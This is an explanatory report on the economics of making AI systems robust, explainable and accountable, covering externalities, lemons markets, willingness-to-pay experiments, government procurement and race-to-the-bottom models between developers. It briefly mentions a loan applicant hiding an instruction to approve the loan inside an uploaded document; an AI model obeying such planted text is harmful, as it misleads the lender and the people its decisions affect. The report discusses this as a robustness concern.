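# Incentives for AI researchers and manufacturers to build robust, explainable and accountable systems

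## What do the three properties mean, and why might a market undersupply them?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) respond to incentives such as sales, salaries, research grants, publications, fines and lawsuits, which make some ways of building a system more rewarding than others. Many governments want developers to build systems that are robust, explainable and accountable. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, includes all three properties in its principles. The governments that adopted it hoped to make trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

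A company has a commercial reason to make its AI systems robust, explainable or accountable when doing so earns or saves the company more than it costs. Economists expect markets to undersupply a property when much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer and seller, or when buyers cannot tell whether a product has it. Both conditions are common in AI, though how much harm they do is disputed.

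Suppose, for example, that a bank licenses a general-purpose AI model from its developer, adapts it to read loan applications and bank statements, and relies on its recommendations when deciding who gets a loan. Financial firms commonly buy in AI. A survey of UK financial firms, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, put AI adoption at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the survey also found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm.

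### The three properties in a loan decision

Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when inputs are unusual, conditions change or someone attacks it. The bank's model might have been trained on years of low interest rates and then be used in a recession. It might have to assess a fruit picker whose whole income arrives in three months, or an applicant who hides an instruction to approve the loan inside an uploaded document. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US standards agency is now revising, adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. For the bank, that could mean passing the fruit picker's application to a loan officer. NIST also warns that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A model that fits the last five years of repayments very closely may predict the sixth year less well than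 a model with a looser fit.

Explainability is how far people can learn why a system produced a given output. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that it would have made the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, gives a similar example and calls it a counterfactual explanation. It is one type of post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has decided. Another type estimates how much each factor, such as income or credit history, contributed to the result. Post-hoc explanations may not match how the model decided, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

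Interpretability research explains a model more directly, by studying its internal workings. The terminology is not settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it got there, while NIST uses the two words the other way round. Anyone reading a law or contract that uses either word has to check which sense the drafters meant.

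Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for a system's behaviour and bear consequences for harm. Much of the literature starts from a 2007 definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *No One to Blame* (2026) applies to AI: an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta, which in 1215 set up a body of 25 barons, let any four of them take a complaint to the king, and allowed the barons to use force if he gave no redress. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction, however much information is shared. For this reason, *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, does not treat accountability as a synonym for transparency or explainability. For example, a bank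 is not accountable if it sends every refused applicant a letter clearly explaining the decision but never has to correct or pay for a mistake.

A lender's system can be robust, explainable or accountable without being the other two. A simple scoring rule is easy to explain but may fail in a recession, while a complex model may hold up well but be hard to explain. A lender can also promptly compensate people for a poor model's errors without ever fixing the model.

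### The parties, and who pays

At least six parties have a stake in the loan decision. The researcher, at a university or inside a company, finds ways to make models more robust or easier to explain. The provider develops the general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The deployer adapts or uses the model in a product or decision, and the buyer pays for it. Here the bank is both deployer and buyer. The applicant is the affected person, and a financial regulator supervises the bank.

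The OECD distinguishes "AI actors", who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, from "stakeholders", a wider group that also includes people the system affects. The applicant is a stakeholder but not an actor. She did not choose the model, has no contract with the provider, and can take her business elsewhere only after she is refused.

Knowledge is also split between developers and deployers, and each holds information the other needs. Developers make the early design decisions and know things that nobody downstream can see. Deployers choose the setting, may retrain the model, and are the first to see how it affects people. After weighing public comments on where responsibility should lie, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that both should be accountable.

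| Property | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The provider, for training and testing; the bank, for monitoring | The bank, through fewer bad loans and fewer good customers turned away; applicants, through fewer wrong refusals |
| Explainability | The provider, for research and documentation; the bank, for tools and staff | The bank's own model checkers; the regulator; refused applicants |
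| Accountability | The provider and the bank, for records, reviews and compensation | Applicants who suffer a wrong decision; the wider public, if the prospect of paying makes companies careful |

### Costs that fall outside the sale

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case similar to the loan example, in which a company's inferred profile of a person is wrong and the person bears the cost, perhaps without ever learning why. The company therefore has only a weak incentive of its own to prevent the error.

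These invented figures show why a bank might not adopt a worthwhile safeguard. Each year its lending model wrongly refuses loans to 2,000 creditworthy people with unusual incomes. The bank loses £100 of profit on each, or £200,000 in total. Each applicant goes without a van, a course or a repair and is £500 worse off, a total of £1 million. The bank could prevent all of these errors by having trained staff review unusual applications, at a cost of £600,000 a year. Society as a whole would gain £1.2 million, but the bank declines because it would recover only £200,000 of what it spent.

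The same sum shows what would change the bank's mind. Let *b* be the bank's own saving, *H* the applicants' loss, *c* the cost of the safeguard, and *s* the share of the applicants' loss that the bank expects to bear through compensation, fines or lost custom. The safeguard pays for the bank when

*b* + *sH* > *c*

With these figures, *s* has to exceed 40%. A fine or damages award that raises *s* from 5% to 25% gives the bank a real incentive but doesn't change its decision.

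Several features of AI harms keep *s* low. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. They write that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. They give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

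The loan case has all of these features in a milder form. A loss of £500 is too small for most people to sue over, even when 2,000 people suffer it. A weakness that shows only in a recession may surface after the managers who approved the model have moved on. And a wrong refusal could come from the provider's training data, the bank's adaptation or the lending team's cut-off score. More generally, Bengio and colleagues say that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that outsiders rarely have full information about how any of them managed the risk.

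Externalities can also be benefits. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to make models robust, and publishes it, helps every rival of the company that paid for the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of the companies that build the most advanced models, lists these spillovers and race pressure between developers among the reasons to expect too little safety research. It finds far less evidence of seriously distorted incentives for ordinary product accidents and for frequent, low-severity accidents.

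That finding partly counts against the loan example, since wrong refusals are frequent and individually small. A company has good reason to fix small, frequent faults when the people who suffer them are its customers and can complain or leave. But a refused applicant is not yet the bank's customer, was never the provider's, and may not know there was a fault.

There is less evidence for the general claim than its popularity suggests. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic principles and research in other fields. It also noted that releasing a risky model can damage a company's reputation, which over the long run may give the company a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)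 argues more confidently that AI firms keep large private gains without bearing the full social cost, and proposes putting a price on the harmful activities.

### Quality that the buyer cannot see

The provider might still profit from the safeguard by building it once and selling it to many customers. Four banks like the one above, each willing to pay up to £200,000 a year, would more than cover a cost of £600,000. But the banks would pay only if they could tell that the safeguard worked.

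Information asymmetry exists when a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can check. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how it can drive good products out of a market. For example, a market might contain two equally common loan models. The robust one costs its provider £90,000 per customer to supply and is worth £120,000 to a bank. The fragile one costs £20,000 and is worth £40,000. Banks would buy both at suitable prices if they could tell them apart. Because they can't, they will pay at most the average value of £80,000, so the robust model's provider loses £10,000 on every sale and withdraws. Banks then work out that only fragile models remain and offer no more than £40,000, which keeps the robust model off the market even though it is worth £30,000 more to banks than it costs to supply.

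The outcome is even worse in Akerlof's own version, where no cars sell at all. Sellers hold cars of every quality, spread evenly from worthless upwards, and buyers value any given car 50% more than its seller does. At any price, sellers offer only the cars they value at less than that price, so the average car on offer is worth half the price to its seller and three-quarters of it to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse every price, even though they value each car more than its seller does.

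Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and economists disagree about whether even used cars fit the model. Sellers offer warranties and guard their reputations. Buyers hire inspectors, an expense that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts among the ongoing costs of unequal information. All of these devices are expensive for a seller of bad goods to imitate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that audits and certification of AI are informative for the same reason. Its argument has an inherent limit, which is that better information will not restore the incentive where the externality is large. For example, a bank may know exactly how many applicants its model will wrong and still not bear their losses.

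Kun compares AI products with Wi-Fi equipment, which manufacturers submit for compatibility testing because consumers will not buy a hotspot that works with only some devices. The buyer notices such a fault within minutes. Kun thinks neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable in that way.

Unlike Akerlof's used-car sellers, AI providers do not fully understand what they are selling. A provider does know more than the bank about the training data, the safety problems that came up in development and the results of internal tests. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and that computer scientists cannot yet give solid, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Part of the problem is therefore that neither buyer nor seller knows enough about the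 system. Disclosure rules cannot reveal what nobody knows, and a provider may have little commercial reason to find out.

### Why one incentive does not serve all three

Robustness is the closest of the three properties to ordinary product quality. A bank loses money when a model approves bad loans, and it will notice the defaults. But its accounts don't show the profit it loses when the model wrongly refuses a good applicant. Banks are therefore likely to press providers much harder about bad approvals than about wrongful refusals. Rare conditions also get less attention, because a buyer can test a model on past data but not on a future recession.

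The kind of explanation needed from an AI system depends largely on who wants it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a model behaves overall, which matter mainly to developers, model checkers and regulators, from explanations of a single decision, which matter more to the individual customer. The bank has its own reasons to want the overall explanation, since firms are wary of relying on models they do not understand and supervisors generally expect them to explain models in critical uses. Even so, half the respondents to the 2024 edition of the UK survey said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that providers may be reluctant, for proprietary reasons, to explain how their models work.

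An explanation of a single decision mostly benefits the applicant, who doesn't pay for it and can't tell whether it is faithful or merely plausible. If plausible explanations are cheaper to produce, Akerlof's reasoning applies here too, and they would tend to displace faithful ones.

Accountability is the hardest of the three properties to sell, because it raises the supplier's own expected costs. Suppose the bank keeps no detailed record of its model's decisions, and wronged applicants recover 2% of their £1 million loss. Good records would raise that share to 20%, and the bank's expected bill from £20,000 to £200,000, on top of the cost of keeping the records. The extra money would go to people with a fair claim to it, but the errors would continue, because the bank would install the safeguard only if applicants recovered at least 40% of their loss. A bank that had already installed the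 safeguard would face none of these claims and could keep records cheaply. Willingness to be held to account might therefore signal quality, if buyers or regulators look for it.

### Incentive, conduct and result

Claims that a law, prize or contract "encourages trustworthy AI" tend to conflate three questions: whether an incentive exists, whether it changes people's conduct, and whether that change makes the system better. Suppose a regulator starts to fine banks that refuse loans without giving reasons. The text of the rule and the record of fines show that the incentive exists. To learn whether it changes conduct, someone has to compare banks under the rule with similar banks outside it, or the same banks before and after. If the banks respond by buying software that writes plausible reasons, their conduct has changed but the lending model has not. Only tests of the model, and of how well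 the stated reasons match its behaviour, can show whether the system improved.

Kun describes accountability as a chain of steps, each of which follows the one before only with some probability: a forum asks for an explanation, the responsible party responds, the two discuss it, the forum judges, a sanction follows, and the developer updates the system. He observes that writers on accountability usually leave out the update, though the purpose of accountability is better behaviour in future. If each of the five steps after the initial request had a 70% chance of following, only about 17% of requests would end in a changed system. Kun's diagram also allows loops and short cuts, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

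A change that improves a system's test results may not improve the system. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment on language models that were given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A buyer choosing by test scores would have seen almost no difference between them.

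## Do buyers pay for robust and explainable AI?

Many consumers say they would pay more for transparent AI. Usercentrics, a company that sells software for managing data consent, commissioned a 2026 survey in which 52% said they would pay extra for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. They accepted an average premium of 7%, and in Germany 73% accepted 9%, according to Bernama's *Usercentrics: Over Half Consumers Will Pay Premium For AI Transparency*. The survey did not commit respondents to paying. When researchers make people choose between products, or give them money to spend, people place some value on explanations, though often very little, and some would rather not see them.

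### Inferring a price from choices

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each respondent several products side by side and ask which one they would take, rather than asking what a feature is worth. Assistant A might explain its recommendations and cost €5 a month, while assistant B gives no explanations and costs €3. The next pair has a different mix of price, accuracy and explanation. Some designs, such as the electricity-tariff survey in Hochschule Nordhausen's *Marketing textbook, chapter 7*, also let people refuse every option, so that a feature doesn't look valuable merely because respondents had to pick something.

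Because the features vary independently of one another, the researchers can work out how strongly each one sways people's choices. In a simple version, an assistant's appeal is

*V* = *aE* − *kp*

where *E* is 1 if the assistant explains itself and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the monthly price, and *a* and *k* are weights that the researchers estimate from the choices. If *d* is A's appeal minus B's, the model puts the probability that someone picks A at 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)). An explanation is worth *a*/*k*, the price rise that exactly cancels its appeal. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.2 per euro, which makes an explanation worth €3 a month. At equal prices, 65% of people would pick the assistant that explains itself. At €2 more, 55% would, and at €5 more only 40%.

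*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports such an experiment on personal AI assistants, with more than 1,000 respondents in Germany. People would pay for explainability only if the price was small, because minor costs were enough to cancel the value they placed on it. They hardly cared about energy efficiency. The Usercentrics survey found German consumers much more willing to pay. Some of that difference may arise because the survey asked about a different kind of transparency four years later, but people also usually say they would pay more when they aren't shown a cheaper product.

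*Trade-offs in AI assistant choice* (Ioku, Song and Watamura, 2024) found that participants in Japan put transparency ahead of performance. Someone can rank transparency above performance and still pay little for either, so this conflicts with the German result less than it seems to. Rankings also depend on which options the researchers offer. Studies often measure a feature's importance as the gap in appeal between its best and worst versions, divided by the total of these gaps for all features. If accuracy ranges only from 90% to 93% while explanations range from none to complete, explanations will look important.

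In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used that measure to review 28 choice experiments on medical AI. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 applications covered. They also cite evidence that choice experiments predict more than 93% of real choices. That figure may not apply to explanations, since few people have compared two assistants' explanations.

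Buyers also disagree about which explanations they want. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) found that people prefer specific reasons to general ones in loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations, such as the income at which the bank would have approved the loan, were unpopular except after a refusal. Users may also barely notice an explanation that took real work to produce. In a randomised trial reported in *Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023), an AI system helped people spot forged signatures, and one group also saw post-hoc explanations of its results. Those explanations only slightly increased how explainable people found the system.

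### Explanations in a game with real money

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, had 449 Americans run a virtual lemonade stand for small amounts of real money. Each day the players decided how many cups to make, and an adviser then suggested a number. Everyone got the same quality of advice under one of five labels. Two labels named only the source, either a human expert or an algorithm. The other three added that the algorithm used several years of sales data. One of those three also mentioned the player's own sales and market demand, and another claimed 90% certainty.

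On the last day, players said how much they would pay to keep the advice. The average offer was 1.005 game coins for the unexplained algorithm and 1.774 for an explained one, which is 76.5% more. A coin was worth two US cents, so the difference was about a cent and a half. Explanations also made players less likely to abandon the advice after a mistake. When it failed badly on day 7, the share of players who followed it dropped by 41% without an explanation, but by only 16% and 21% with the two more detailed labels.

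Ben David and colleagues found no significant differences in payment among the three explanations, so a provider may see little reason to spend more on a fuller explanation than on the vague sentence about sales data. None of the three described where the advice came from. For most of the game, the researchers had the adviser recommend the exact number of cups that customers would later want. Players were paying for plausible explanations, which a seller can offer even when they are unfaithful.

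Ben David and colleagues attributed the higher payments to trust, though players' scores on a trust questionnaire had no significant association with what they offered. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to pay any monthly fee. Among those willing to pay, people with greater trust would not pay significantly more. Trust may therefore affect whether people buy AI more than it affects how much they will pay.

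### Loan officers who avoid explanations

People who use a lending model at work have other motives. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender that was making real $10,000 loans. The participants wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonus depended on repayment.

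Each participant considered two unemployed loan applicants, one classed by the AI as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Under the preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could approve both loans or only one, and a randomly selected participant's answers would decide what the lender did. The plan called for 2,500 people, split evenly between two pay schemes. One group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and the other would receive $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

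Participants could choose whether to see an explanation, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% wanted the prediction and about 45% wanted the explanation. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points (19.5% in relative terms) more likely to avoid the explanation, which implies that about 45% of people on fixed pay avoided it, compared with 54% of people on the bonus.

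Chan thinks they were avoiding evidence of discrimination. Some explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers. People who saw this were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the two applicants equally, against the AI's profit-maximising advice. Someone who never opened the explanation could follow that advice with less guilt. When Chan tested this idea by replacing race and gender with arbitrary details, the gap between the pay schemes almost vanished. It also shrank when participants expected a purely financial explanation.

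Other participants disapproved of people who chose not to find out whether race and gender mattered. When Chan let them cut the pay of people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, they took 13.3% of earnings, and the penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out. Under the registered plan, taking a dollar from someone cost only a cent, so the penalties measure disapproval better than willingness to pay for enforcement.

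A bank could therefore buy good explanation software and see little change if its lending staff earn commission and can leave the explanations unopened. The experiment differs from a real bank, where staff make many such decisions, with much more than a dollar at stake, under discrimination law. Those differences could make staff more or less inclined to avoid the explanations.

The second experiment in Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), planned for 1,000 participants, removed the fairness question and tested whether people recognise a useful explanation. Participants had to guess whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, and could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the researcher draws a random price and anyone who bid at least that much buys at that price.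 In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), which prices access to an AI tool in the same way, a $0.25 bid commits the bidder to any price up to $0.25. The method rewards honest bids because people who bid more than the explanation is worth to them risk overpaying, and people who bid less risk missing a bargain.

After a first bid, participants learned that the borrower had spent a two-year employment gap on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant dismissal. This news made the explanation more valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gap is the main factor behind half of these high-risk labels, and that 80% of borrowers with the label default. Before the news, participants should guess "default" whatever the explanation is, and they will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose that,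 given the training programme, 80% of borrowers whose label came mainly from the gap repaid, while 80% of the rest defaulted. Without the explanation, participants can now be right only 50% of the time. With it, they can still be right 80% of the time, so the explanation adds 30 percentage points of accuracy, compared with none before the news.

Bids fell by 25.6% when they should have risen. They rose only when Chan guided participants through how the two pieces of information fit together, in which case the increase was 23.7%. Lending staff often have information about an applicant that the model lacks, so the same mistake would reduce demand for explanations where they could help most.

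Low demand for explainable AI is sometimes reasonable. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Systems that explained their reasoning led to worse decisions than systems that only gave a recommendation, because the explanations made bad advice more convincing.

### Paying for quality that buyers can see

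There is less evidence on what people would pay for robustness. The closest experiment is a simulated market in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would generalise to new cases. This is part of robustness, but the experiment did not test changing conditions or attacks.

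With both scores hidden, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing only the accuracy score helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. Even participants who saw both scores handed over only about 58% of tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they could have. If real buyers behave similarly, a provider has more to gain from raising the accuracy score on the label than from improving performance in conditions the label leaves out.

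### What companies ask of AI suppliers

Companies' stated priorities when buying AI are mostly capability, security and cost, although they can test products and negotiate contracts and so might be expected to demand more than consumers do. The research firm Futurum found that technical expertise was the top criterion for choosing an AI vendor, at 52%, followed by data handling and privacy controls at 51% and price at 45%. In a much smaller poll of 70 people, Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, 36% picked performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other systems, and 23% data privacy and security. The poll did not include explainability as an option. EY (2026) found that security was the top attribute businesses look for in technology suppliers generally.

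An AI buyer needs to distinguish the confidentiality of its data from the model's resistance to attack. A supplier that encrypts a bank's data and never trains on it has kept that data confidential, but its model may still follow an instruction hidden in a loan application. Only resistance to that kind of attack counts as robustness. The survey answers on "data handling" and "privacy" mostly concern confidentiality. So does a finding reported in 2025 by the venture capital firm a16z, that larger companies tended to use open models more because they could run them on their own premises, for data security and compliance.

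Reliability matters to buyers. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* classes 69% of software buyers in its 2026 survey as "balanced adopters", who want both innovation and reliability. The figure therefore doesn't show what they would give up for reliability. Constellation Research's *Here's what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* (2026) describes executives who wanted governance and the freedom to change supplier, and who by the middle of the year had been shocked by the size of their AI bills.

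What buyers do is better evidence of demand than what they say they want. According to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, a purchase that includes generative AI features involves 14 people on average, compared with seven for a purchase without them, and more than 60% of business buyers pay for some form of trial. Trials give providers an incentive to make models that work in the customer's own setting, but they reward robustness only to conditions that arise during the trial. Demand for explanations looks even weaker, since many UK financial firms use AI that they only partly understand.

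Buyers also lose influence once they have bought. Rallies reports that 71% of organisations in an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives find it difficult to switch their main AI vendor. They had suffered an average of six AI disruptions in two years, from causes including price rises, withdrawn models and worsening performance. A provider has less reason to prevent such problems if it expects its customers to stay despite them.

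### Governments as buyers

A government can require robustness or documentation in the AI it buys, without passing a law that binds every developer. Suppose it costs a provider £3 million to test and document a model to an official standard, and private customers would pay only £1 million extra. The provider won't do the work for them alone. A government contract worth £5 million in profit, open only to suppliers that meet the standard, would make the work worthwhile. Private customers may then benefit too, since one version of a model is cheaper to maintain than two.

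US federal rules come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements in particular cases. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, applies the policy to contracts. It directs agencies to make sure they can monitor and evaluate what they buy and to avoid dependence on one vendor, and it bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

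In December 2025 the office added rules for large language models in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, and must write two principles into contracts, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". These rules reward general documentation but do not require a vendor to explain why a model produced a particular answer.

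Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, public bodies must choose the "most advantageous" tender, so they can consider quality as well as price. The Act does not set a standard for AI, but the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works and what its risks are. Departments have to get much of this information from their suppliers, which gives them a reason to prefer suppliers that will provide it.

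The US rules address robustness through testing, and both countries' rules address accountability, mainly by making the public body answerable for the system. How much pressure the rules put on the provider depends on the contract. If an agency has promised citizens an appeal but has no right to make its vendor correct a faulty model, it will have to deal with the vendor's errors itself.

### Does a reputation for safety win customers?

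People who believe that safety helps sell AI could point to Anthropic, a developer that presents itself as focused on safety and has sold well to large companies. In a 2026 survey of 100 chief information officers, a16z found that 44% of companies were using Anthropic's models in production, and that this share had grown more since May 2025 than any other leading developer's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was still ahead at 78%, and that a16z is an investor in OpenAI.

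Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that buyers pay for safety, because its models also became more capable over the period. For example, a safety-branded developer might compete with one rival for 100 contracts and win 60. In trials, 60 of the buyers found its model better, and it won 39 of their contracts. The other 40 found the two models equally good, and it won 21 of theirs, one more than an even split. Someone who saw only the total of 60 wins would credit the safety brand with far more than that one extra contract.

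The a16z survey leans towards capability as the explanation for Anthropic's gains, which it links to coding and model performance. It also finds that the leading supplier differs from one use to another. A reputation for safety applies to the whole company, so it should help in customer service as well as in coding, unless buyers care about safety much more in some uses than in others. Sales can also produce a reputation. In its 2025 survey, a16z said Anthropic had gained, along with revenue, the scale and reputation that traditional large enterprises value.

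A better test would hold the model fixed. Researchers could run a conjoint experiment in which purchasing managers compare suppliers whose safety records, perhaps shown as published ratings, vary independently of price and test scores. They could also track a developer's sales after a safety scandal that left its models unchanged. If customers left while price and performance stayed the same and rivals released nothing new, the loss of reputation would be the most likely cause.

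## Does competition make developers cut back on safety?

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose sales to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this and finds only limited evidence that several leading developers' voluntary safety measures will work in the long term. Economists have built many models of this competitive pressure but have hardly measured it. In most of the models, competition reduces safety when the first developer to finish takes most of the reward and a disaster hurts everyone. But competition can reduce everyday failures if customers notice them and can switch to another developer.

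These models usually treat safety as a single quantity, such as the chance that a system does not cause a disaster. Robustness is the closest of the three properties to this quantity. The models leave out explainability, and they include accountability only when a developer has to pay for harm.

### Winning by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

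A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

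*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60%. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

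| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it chooses. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because a higher level would tempt the second team to cut its own safety to win. Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

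Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams and reducing enmity would usually improve safety. Their model assumes a race that ends when one team wins, with no customers or regulators who could punish a careless team along the way.

### Two developers who would both rather be cautious

A simpler example shows why developers might rush even if all of them dislike the result. Two developers are preparing rival lending models. Each can spend six months testing its model against recessions and hidden instructions, or release it at once. These invented figures are their profits:

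| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A £60m, B £60m | A £10m, B £80m |
| **A releases at once** | A £80m, B £10m | A £30m, B £30m |

If B tests, A earns £80 million by releasing at once and £60 million by testing. If B releases at once, A earns £30 million by doing the same and £10 million by testing. A earns more by releasing at once whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release at once and earn £30 million each, half of what they would have earned if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

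*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this structure fits the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. It argues that racing may bring less benefit than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race too. In the example, if B can abandon its tests as soon as A releases, A's reward for rushing may be much closer to £30 million than to £80 million.

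### What could change the developers' choice

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, began with the reasons companies in most industries have to make safe products. Customers pay less for unsafe products or avoid them. Failures damage a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation. AI companies share these incentives, but Askell and colleagues thought the incentives were weaker in AI, partly because customers, regulators and even developers know too little about how safe a complex model is. A company that expects a new system to give it a large and sudden lead may also care little about how the market will react later.

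Competition makes it more valuable to release early. A company that releases first may lock in customers and secure scarce data, chips and researchers. If it gets ahead by spending less on safety, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues thought these cuts could continue until winning was barely worthwhile. They also acknowledged that later entrants have advantages, such as learning from the leader's research and from how the market responds. Some studies find that these often outweigh the advantages of being first. Their argument therefore applies only where being first is at least moderately valuable.

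Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues say the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning how confident each company is that the other will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs. The table below shows the effect of each of these four by changing the lending example one step at a time, with each row keeping the changes above it.

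| Change to the example | Factor | How sure A must be that B will test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | A never tests |
| Rushing while the other tests earns £50m, not £80m | Low advantage | More than 67% |
| Testing while the other rushes earns £20m, not £10m | Low exposure | More than 50% |
| Testing together earns £70m each, not £60m | Shared upside | More than 33% |
| Rushing together earns £25m each, not £30m | Shared downside | More than 20% |

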